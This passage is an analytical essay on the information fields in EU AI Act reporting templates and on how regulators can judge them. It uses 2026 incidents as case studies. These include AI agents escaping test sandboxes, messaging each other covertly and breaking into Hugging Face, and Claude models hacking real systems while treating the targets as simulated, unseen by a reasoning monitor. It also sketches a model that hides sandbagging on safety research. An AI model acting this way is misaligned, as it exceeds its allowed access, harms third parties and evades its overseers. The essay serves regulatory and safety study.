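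If the template adds a field on how often testers got past the safeguards, the Office can inspect only the companies that give worrying answers. In this example, 10% of companies do, and a quarter of those have the flaw, compared with about 0.6% of the rest. Inspections then cost an average of €0.1 million per model, and missed flaws cost another €0.1 million. The total falls from €0.6 million to €0.2 million, so the field is worth €0.4 million per model. The field would be worth nothing if companies with flawed safeguards gave the same answers as everyone else, however long the answers were.

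The exercise works even though nobody knows the real probabilities. The analyst writes down the best and worst plausible answers to a field and considers whether the regulator would act differently on them. Developers report energy use to two significant figures, for example, but hardly any answer would lead the AI Office to restrict a model for safety reasons. At most, the energy figure could expose an implausible compute figure.

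### Five questions for any field

- Is it specific?
- Could an outsider check the answer?
- Can a reader compare answers between companies?
- Does the answer arrive before the decision?
- Does it reach someone who can act on it?

A field is specific if two honest employees with the same records would give nearly the same answer. An outsider can check the answer if there is something to compare it with, such as the chip-days that developers report alongside training compute.

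The numbers developers report are not always comparable. In the Model Documentation Form, developers report to two significant figures how much computation a model uses to answer requests, but the European Commission lets each developer choose which task to measure. If one company measures the generation of 100,000 tokens and another measures 1,000, the first will report a figure about 100 times higher even if their models are equally efficient. A reader can correct for the number of tokens but can't easily correct for a difference in the kind of task.

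The last question is about staff as well as legal powers, because a long report has not really reached anyone if nobody at the regulator has time to read it. In July 2026, the AI Office had 38 people in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

The table scores one strong and one weak field from each of the four EU documents, with 2 for yes, 1 for partly and 0 for no. The scores are based on the assumption that the AI Office is using the information to make a decision about safety.

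| Document | Field | Specific | Checkable | Comparable | In time | Reaches someone who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Training compute | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Model Documentation Form | Reasons for key design choices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Public summary | Most-scraped internet domains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Public summary | Private datasets that are not publicly known | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
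| Safety and Security Framework | Forecast of when the company will reach a higher level of risk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety and Security Framework | Description of risk processes and measures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Model Report | Random samples from evaluations | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model Report | Why the company considers the risk acceptable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Training compute loses a point for comparability because developers choose their own counting method. Both fields from the Model Documentation Form lose a point in the last column because the AI Office sees the form only on request. The design field calls for about 200 words on "how and why key design choices were made", and a company could write almost anything there.

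The list of domains could matter for safety if it included, for example, a large archive of virology papers. Website owners can look for the developer's crawler in their own records, but outsiders cannot check the ranking. A private collection of laboratory results might matter more, but if the existence of such a dataset is not public, developers only have to describe it in general terms.

The AI Office can later compare the forecast in the Framework with events, but each company defines its own risk levels. The other Framework field requires only a "high-level description" (the Code, quoted in METR, 2025) of what the company does about risk. A company would satisfy this by stating that it monitors its models, even if it monitored only a small fraction of their use.

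Random samples are the best evidence in the Model Report, because the AI Office can read what the model did and ask for more. The company's own judgement that a risk is acceptable has the same weakness as a goodwill estimate, but the company must at least name conditions that would undermine that judgement, and the Office can watch for them.

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because the description of risk processes would get four points out of ten for reaching the right office on time, even though it may contain nothing useful. The separate scores are more helpful for finding easy improvements. For this field, drafters could have companies name each monitoring system and give the share of model activity it covers.

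A field can also require specific information that doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) shows that the Model Report must set out the principles a model should follow and how it should prioritise them. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, some large developers already wrote such documents, and the Code made the practice a commitment. But these documents describe how the developer intends the model to behave, so the AI Office needs other fields to find out whether it does.

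### No field for early warnings: the Hugging Face intrusion

Events in 2026 allow a harder test: whether an honest answer would have revealed a problem in time. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never meant to release.

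A later OpenAI technical report shows that there were warning signs weeks earlier. The software server in the table supplied programs to OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to have little or no other access to the outside world.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | By now, agents have reached the internet through a flaw in the server; around this time, an internal team notices some of the activity |
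| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents that are probing OpenAI's network during a test; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that someone has administrator control of the server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and links it to Hugging Face |
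| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its AI-assisted detection system picked up the attack and how the company reported it to the police and other law enforcement agencies. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who was the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's role from a company blog post.

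Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the attack, but does not give the date. Benifei may therefore have been wrong about the Office, or OpenAI may have notified it after the blog post. The attack was already over by then, so the notification could not have prevented it.

None of the four EU documents would have given an earlier warning. An honest Model Report on GPT-5.6 Sol could have shown that the model was good at hacking, but OpenAI had no release date for the research prototype, so it had no deadline for reporting on it. The adequacy assessment that the drafters dropped from the Code came closest because it would have covered risks during development, but it would have helped only if the duty applied to a research prototype and OpenAI had foreseen the problem.

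This leaves the duty to report serious incidents, for which the Commission has a separate template. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file. However, the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not file a report about a case in May in which its agents allegedly tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, a software registry. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

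Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a second case from May, in which its agents took over a German website. Euractiv writes that it did not. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had received an incident report from the company, but the spokesperson may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

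It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers accidents during testing, since it exempts research. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is considering formal investigations of both companies over their incidents. One possible ground is that they failed to assess risks properly during internal research, although some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such research.

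American state laws might not have covered the attack either. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of reportable incident. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A report is meant to start an investigation, but a company may not know whether an incident meets all these conditions until it has investigated.

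A better field would cover any attempt by a model to leave its test environment, including failed attempts and attempts by models the company does not plan to release. It would have given OpenAI a reason to contact the AI Office after the events of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. But the company might have described them as unrelated security problems. According to its technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that agents had been leaving messages for one another on the server, or how much this mattered.

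Arnold and Llerena also list questions that a useful incident report should answer, including how strong the test environment was, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI answered several of them in its technical report. For example, it detected the break-in eight days after it started, and there had been similar incidents. Developers can therefore fill in such fields, at least after an investigation. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

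### When the developer does not know: Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

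Anthropic found the first three incidents only when it searched the records of 141,006 past test runs, according to its July disclosure. Irregular, an outside partner, provided the test environment, according to the same disclosure. Anthropic describes the tests as open-ended, with no set method. The search missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for an outside review.

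For about seven months, then, an honest report on the January incident would have been blank. The random samples in the Model Report would probably not have helped either. The three July incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of five runs would have had about a 1 in 4,700 chance of including any of the six. Companies provide samples for each evaluation separately, which improves the odds for a small test, but the samples can still easily miss a rare event.

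Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had rerun parts of the tests with clearer signs that the targets were real, and Mythos 5 usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A regulator with only the July account might have demanded a better firewall without addressing the models' behaviour. Incident templates therefore need a date by which the company must confirm or revise its explanation.

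A new field could still uncover some things a developer does not know, if someone has to investigate to answer it. A company that believes its tests are isolated will honestly write "isolated". If it must instead state who tried to connect to the internet from inside the test, and when, it has a good chance of discovering the error. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned.

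The models' behaviour is harder to discover in this way. Anthropic's checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", where misalignment means behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. The company had never run a cybersecurity test that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted area. It had published milder examples of the same behaviour, so a regulator could have known about the tendency but not how severe it was.

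One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. The company's other new monitors would have caught it. This is another reason not to accept a general statement that a company monitors its models. The AI Office needs to know which past incidents each monitor catches when the company tests it on them.

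### When the developer chooses the measure

A report's findings depend on the choice of test, as Anthropic's later work illustrates. When the company recreated a faulty test like the one in the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real targets. A company could report the improvement, stress the remaining 30%, or run an easier test in which the problem never appears.

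The EU templates do have a place for such a finding. Loss of human oversight is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and the Model Report covers all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk. But the developer largely chooses which evaluations to run, and even an accurately reported score can mislead without a comparison. Suppose a model puts less effort into safety research than into other work, without showing it. It completes 30% of a set of coding tasks when the developer presents them as safety research, and 50% when the developer presents them as research on making models more capable. A developer that ran only the first test might conclude that the tasks were hard.

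Drafters could close this gap by requiring developers to test a model on pairs of tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, and to report both scores. Developers could still choose the tasks, but would find it harder to mistake a model's unwillingness for inability. Anthropic made a similar comparison after its incidents and found that Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when given added clues that the attack was not authorised.

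The AI Office does not have to accept a company's choice of test. It can commission independent evaluations, including of a model's source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, but it would need some reason to suspect a problem.

If a template recorded only completion rates, the AI Office could not tell an open refusal from a hidden failure. It would want to know the difference, because a company can find another way to do the work after an open refusal but may rely on poor research after a hidden failure.

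### When outsiders see less than the company

A company may publish its conclusion about a risk but withhold the evidence. If it reports only that a model's risk is low, readers cannot tell whether the safeguards work well or the model is just not yet capable of much harm.

A field that recorded only the level of risk would say "low" regardless of why the risk was low. The reason matters for the next decision, since a model that is safe only because its abilities are limited may have a more capable successor within months. The Model Report handles this fairly well because it includes the conditions that would undermine the company's conclusion, which should show what that conclusion depends on.

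Another field in a public report will not help if the company can redact the answer. A company may show the evidence to an outside reviewer, but the AI Office needs it too. The Office's right to an unredacted Model Report may not be enough, because a company's voluntary reports may contain examples that the Model Report does not.

### Fixed fields and measured quantities

Some of the weaknesses in these forms can be defended. Drafters cannot foresee every danger, and a detailed field may soon be out of date. Anthropic did not anticipate the combination of circumstances that led to its incidents, so a committee drafting a form in 2025 would hardly have done better. If the drafters had listed every cybersecurity test that mattered in 2025, companies might now be spending time on tests that all their models pass.

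Arnold and Llerena propose giving regulators the power to change what companies must report, including by dropping events that everyone now understands. Another option is to keep detailed tests in an annex that the AI Office can revise often, and reserve the form for questions that should last. As long as companies test models in isolation, it will be worth knowing whether a model has reached a system it was not supposed to reach, and what has surprised the company most since its last report.

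The AI Office can also fill gaps with individual requests. It wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. But such requests help only once the Office knows that something has happened.

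When fields ask for precise numbers, companies may also improve the number while neglecting what it is meant to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk in a simulated market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. The developers learned which skills raised their scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, and invested in those skills. When evaluators kept the test questions private, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but widened on a few. This suggests that secret tests would not fully solve the problem. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect in practice.

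Numbers can also lead regulators to rely less on their own judgement. An official who must justify a decision may find it safer to cite a score than to explain why it is unconvincing. The Code's mixture of results, raw samples and written argument is a reasonable response to this problem, although it takes staff longer to read.

### How far confidentiality answers the case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some safety information secret. A full account of how a model broke out of a test could help attackers, particularly before other users of the same software have fixed the flaw it exploited. When OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, it had reported the flaw to the software's maker, but the two were still working on a patch. Publishing a test's questions also lets developers train on them, which makes a high score mean little. Details of how one company speeds up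 its research could help a less careful rival.

Companies might also look less hard for problems if every discovery led to bad headlines. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a poor one or none. They suggest setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine or anonymise some reports.

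These are mostly arguments against publication. They are much weaker against including a field on a form that only the AI Office receives, since the Office does not compete with developers. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the Model Documentation Form, and the Office can use what it learns to demand a fix or restrict a model without publishing the details. So if a developer says a field is too sensitive for the public, drafters can keep the field and limit who sees it.

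Confidential filing solves only part of the problem. A regulator that stores the weaknesses of every leading model is an attractive target for spies, so some technical details may be safer at the company, where officials can inspect them. The AI Office would also rely on its own small staff to notice what matters. After the Hugging Face attack, outside experts and employees of rival companies quickly raised many of the questions that Arnold and Llerena list. They could do so only because OpenAI had published an account.

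Other governments may need the information too. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to share it with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. But some American state laws restrict what state agencies can share from companies' assessments of their own internal AI use, so a warning about national security could stay with an agency that has no power to act on it.

As a compromise, independent reviewers can tell readers whether redacted material matters without revealing it. After the Hugging Face attack, two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Anthropic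 has agreed to a longer review of its own incidents, in which METR can read records from outside the period in question and staff may share confidential information.

Both companies agreed to these reviews voluntarily, and another company could refuse or choose a less demanding reviewer. The Code's drafters could require a similar statement about redactions in any published summary of a Model Report. They could also have the AI Office publish the blank form, the number of companies that left each field empty, and the fields it found least useful. None of these disclosures would reveal a vulnerability, and they would let outsiders judge whether the form still collects what the Office needs.

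## Checking whether completed reports give real information

Even a specific, checkable field can tell drafters nothing if a company fills it with words that would suit any model. The only way to find out whether companies do this is to read completed reports. Researchers have long studied company accounts this way, and in 2026 they began doing so with the EU's AI templates.

### Empty answers in company accounts

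The 2001 goodwill rule replaced a regular deduction with managers' own estimates, which let researchers study how companies use that freedom. Ramanna and the accounting researcher Ross Watts (2012) looked at companies that had goodwill on their books and whose stock market value had been below the book value of their net assets for two years in a row. When investors value a whole company at less than its recorded net assets, its goodwill has probably lost value. About seven in ten of the companies still recorded no goodwill loss.

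Ramanna and Watts tested two explanations. The first was that managers knew good news that investors did not, in which case the companies or their executives should have been buying the shares. The data did not support this. There was some evidence for the second, that managers avoided write-downs when a loss would have hurt them, for instance by cutting the chief executive's bonus or bringing the company close to the limits in its loan agreements. The sample was fairly small, and a low share price does not prove that any particular division has lost value. But the accounts were audited, so an audit evidently does not prevent empty answers when the rule allows an estimate that nobody can check.

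Written answers are harder to verify than numbers but easy to compare. Stephen Brown and Jennifer Tucker (2011) measured how much American companies changed the part of the annual report in which managers discuss the year's results. In its simplest form, the method counts the words in each text and calculates

similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in this year's text and last year's. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. "We crawled news sites" and "We crawled video sites" share three of their four words, so they score 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75.

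Companies whose business had changed more also rewrote more of their text, and larger rewrites came with larger share price moves. Over about a decade, however, the texts grew longer but changed less from year to year, and share prices reacted less to the changes. A repeated text can still be informative, since the company may have had a quiet year, so an analyst can use the score only to choose which texts to read closely.

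### What developers wrote about their training data

The public summary of training content is the only one of the four EU documents that anyone can read. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft. The search found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

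Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the same Dublin research group, gives the count for 7 August. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one, so there were still about two summaries for each missing one. This ratio is not a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models and the lab makes its own preliminary judgement of which models need one.

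In *Methodology*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) split the template into 242 checks and score a summary 0, 0.5 or 1 on each. They weight each check from 1 to 25 by how much they think the information matters. In a section with only two checks, weighted 25 and 1, a company would get 96% for passing only the first and 4% for passing only the second. Each summary receives one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and another for usefulness (whether readers can find it, understand it and act on it).

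Of the 64 summaries graded by December, 11 got a B+ or better for usefulness and 27 got a D+ or worse. The 11 came from developers such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, Hugging Face and Adobe. Every graded summary from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got a D+, which the lab defines as "inadequate".

These grades do not determine whether a company complied with the law, because the researchers count optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that go beyond the minimum, and they chose the weights themselves. In the original study, one person scored each summary and a second verified the scores, which is weaker than two people scoring separately. Some developers also have an easier task. Bria, for example, trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data.

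#### Three summaries from OpenAI

OpenAI's forms show the kind of answer that can earn a D+. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists only categories in the field for the most-scraped domains, including "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab found in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

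Apart from the model's name and the date of the form, only four answers changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra:

- the model's release date in the EU
- the latest date of the training data
- the period of crawling
- the models that OpenAI used to generate artificial data

Much of the repetition may be accurate, because a company probably reuses most of its data. The change in the crawling period is puzzling, though. The period starts in 2018 for the two older models but in March 2013 for GPT-6 Astra, before OpenAI was founded in 2015. Somebody else may have collected the earliest data, but the form lists only OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot.

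The forms did become more timely. OpenAI dated the GPT-5.2 summary 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before enforcement began. It dated the GPT-6 Astra summary one day before release. The threat of fines seems to have affected when OpenAI filed its summaries more than it affected their content.

Some of the vagueness comes from the template. For all three models, OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, which is a complete answer. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had criticised the template in December 2025 for accepting such broad ranges. An analyst should separate fields that a company answered badly from fields that leave little room for a good answer. A regulator can challenge the company over a bad answer, but has to rewrite the template to fix a bad field.

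### Signs of an empty answer

| Sign | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The text does not change between models | OpenAI's list of website categories | Whether the underlying facts should have changed |
| "Not applicable" where an answer was possible | OpenAI wrote "N/A" under private datasets that are publicly known | The company's own announcements of data deals |
| A method without results | Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a filter for illegal content | Whether it used the filter, and how much the filter removed |
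| A result without conditions | A test score with no number of attempts | How the score changes under other conditions |
| An answer to a different question | Microsoft's Phi-4 document, described below | Whether the answer responds to the question at all |

None of these signs proves that a company is hiding something. For example, "N/A" is correct if no such dataset is public knowledge. For Phi-4, Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft meant the document containing this answer to be the official summary.

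A company can also name a source without giving enough detail to show which data it used. Most developers report using Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but the AI Accountability Lab found that they do not say which version. The archive's contents change with each update, so a publisher cannot tell whether its pages were in the copy that a developer used. OpenAI ticked "other", rather than "yes" or "no", when asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rights holders, and described partnerships that "may include" access to unpublished material.

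Missing conditions matter most for safety tests. Suppose a model succeeds at a cyberattack in 5% of attempts. If a user can try 20 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company could truthfully report either figure, and a reader who does not know the number of attempts cannot tell which was reported.

In its GPT-5.5 system card, a public report on the model's safety, OpenAI (2026) states some test conditions, including that results come from offline tests unless noted. It also treats GPT-5.5's results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with more computation for each answer. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. This may be reasonable, but readers should check which results for Pro come from tests of GPT-5.5, because the extra computation could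 make Pro more dangerous.

### Reports without a set form

Companies that can choose which subjects to report on tend to leave out the most serious ones. Saeri and colleagues examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. They recorded whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts. Language models did the initial coding, and people checked every classification.

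Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. Companies in vulnerable sectors were more likely to mention the risks they faced, but companies that the experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to mention it.

Of the developers of general-purpose models in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The drafters of the EU Code made assessing discrimination optional, but signatories have to assess loss of human oversight. A required list of risks can therefore bring out information that most companies would not volunteer. However, a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. The study also left out some leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange.

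The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers developers more directly, giving each a score out of 100 for what it discloses about its models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed some criteria and added several companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that each developer disclosed less. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

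The index also shows how little a developer may write without a template. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives a 0 to OpenAI's description of how it acquired data for its o3 and o4-mini models. The description was one sentence, beginning "Like OpenAI's other o-series models", that mentioned public data and data from partners, users and human trainers. Despite their faults, the EU summaries contain more, including size ranges and the names of models that produced artificial data.

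California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and, for new models, transparency reports. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework appeared to require for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Outsiders could at least compare the framework with the transparency report, but a company whose framework set no conditions would have been much harder to challenge.

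### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The powers the AI Office has had since 2 August 2026 come from four articles of the AI Act: Article 91 (documents and information), Article 92 (evaluations), Article 93 (corrective measures) and Article 101 (fines). The Commission can fine a company merely for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which gives companies a strong reason to be specific.

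The Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Companies whose models pose systemic risk also got questions about their duties under Article 55.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, reports that the Commission wrote to some developers of the most advanced models to ask how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Separately, it questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions.

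Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but later press reports named OpenAI and Anthropic. She said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. Answers to the question about outside recommendations may give the Office information that the templates do not. A developer attaches evaluators' reports to its Model Report, but those reports do not show whether the company acted on them.

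Little is known about the answers, except that the Commission was assessing those from OpenAI and Anthropic while it considered formal investigations. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it, according to Euractiv.

The copyright requests may have prompted more Chinese developers to publish summaries. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax. By December, its list also included summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, though these companies might have published anyway once fines became possible. The December list still had no summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. The lab acknowledges that Sol may not need a separate summary if it is based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

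The Office also has new ways to identify doubtful answers. 高 describes a complaint tool for the public, a channel for downstream companies that think a developer has not met its duties, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a company never used a filter can report this even if the form looks complete.

### Repairing a weak field with a question

A regulator can often fix an empty answer without changing the template. The AI Office could ask questions like these about the examples above:

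| Answer on the form | Follow-up question |
|---|---|
| Categories of websites | For each type of content, which 100 domains supplied the most data, and what share came from each? |
| Crawling since March 2013 | Who collected the data before your own crawler existed, and did they respect opt-outs? |
| Filters that "may" remove illegal content | Which filters did you run on this model's data, and how much did each remove? |
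| A success rate on a hacking test | How many attempts did the model have, with which tools, and were its safeguards switched on? |

Each question requires a name, a number or a setting, so a general description would clearly be incomplete. The company should also have most of the answers in its records. If the Office puts the same questions to every developer, it can compare the replies, which it cannot do with the original answers.

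Some questions should be about developers' decisions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena argues that they do not have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The Code already does this in part by requiring developers to keep their reasons for choosing an evaluation method in case the Office asks for them. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, similarly argues that a list of a dataset's contents does not explain the practices and reasons behind it.

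The answer to a follow-up question may reach only the regulator, even when the form itself is public. If OpenAI sent the Office a full list of websites, a photographer reading the published summary would still see only the categories, so the Office would also have to make the company correct the summary. If the Office asks every developer the same question, it should add that question to the template, so that getting an answer no longer depends on an official noticing the gap.

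### Who checks reports in finance and in AI

| | American listed companies | AI developers in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | An auditor examines the annual accounts | Evaluators test some models, but nobody has to audit the whole report |
| Standards for the checker | Auditing standards, and a public body that inspects auditors | No settled standards |
| Regulator's review | SEC staff review each company at least once every three years | The AI Office asks questions when it sees a need |
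| Publication of questions and replies | Usually, after the review ends | No routine publication |
| Penalties | Fines, corrected accounts and fraud charges | Fines, corrective measures and restrictions on the model |

Finance has the more complete system. The SEC publishes its questions, so other companies can learn what it considers an inadequate answer, and researchers can study whether the replies improved. The AI Office could also publish its questions after removing trade secrets and security details.

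The AI Office can check a developer's claims about its model more easily than the SEC can check a manager's estimate of goodwill. The SEC cannot measure goodwill independently, because its value depends partly on what managers will do in future. But if a developer reports that its model cannot carry out a certain attack, the Office can test the model. It needs enough skilled staff or contractors to do this, and a model that fails to carry out the attack in a test may still be unsafe.

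Companies usually choose who checks their work, both in financial auditing and in AI evaluation. Financial auditors must follow outside rules about what to examine, but an AI developer and its evaluator can agree on a narrow assignment. The outside auditors that companies have promised to hire under the White House accord will therefore be useful only if someone sets a minimum for what they must examine.

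### What confidential reports leave unknown

The other three EU documents are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well developers complete them. They do not know whether companies copy text from one Model Report to the next, select their "random" samples fairly, or describe the weaknesses of their tests. The poor grades for training summaries are weak evidence about the quality of these documents. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but it also prevents journalists and rival researchers from exposing empty answers.

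This also leaves Ramanna's theory untested on dangerous-capability tests, where it matters most. The published Code gives developers the freedom that the theory predicts, but only the completed reports would show whether they use it to say little. The AI Office could let a few independent researchers grade a sample of reports under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the grades for each field. The researchers could adapt Blankvoort and colleagues' method of splitting a document into small questions and scoring each answer, although the original 242 checks would not suit a Model Report.

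## Forecasting influence over the next templates

Forecasting influence is a harder test than finding the lobbying behind a change that has already happened, because the analyst has to commit to an answer while the drafters are still working. Analysts can make such forecasts now, because American legislators, agencies and companies are writing several reporting rules for AI, and the first review of the EU Code is due by mid-2027.

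### Five questions about a pending template

The analyst answers five questions about a template, ideally before its first draft comes out.

| Question | Answer that favours developers | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the first draft? | Developers, or people who start from developers' documents | Few later changes, because the draft already suits developers |
| Can developers refuse to use it? | Yes | Concessions near the end, when drafters need signatures |
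| Do organised users know which fields they need? | No | Vague fields and little public dispute |
| Can an outsider check the answers? | No | Weak fields that survive for years |
| Do politicians threaten the drafter? | Yes | A sudden change after little consultation |

The answers predict different things, so adding them up is not very useful. For example, if developers wrote the first draft, they may ask for no changes.

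The analyst next checks how often comparable texts changed. The IASB did not carry through 40% of its proposals on financial instruments. In the last round of work on the EU's Model Documentation Form, at least seven of 45 items, or about one in six, became narrower or less precise. Both samples are small, so the analyst uses these rates only as a starting point and adjusts them using the five answers.

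Each forecast needs a date, a probability and a description of the result that would prove it wrong. Someone who did not make the forecast should judge the result. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An analyst who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, so a method with a higher average forecasts worse than one that uses no information.

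The probabilities below are judgements. A handful of templates is too few to prove the method right, but it would be strong evidence against the method if even a few confident forecasts turned out wrong.

### What the American texts require

| Text | What developers report | To whom | Who decides the detail |
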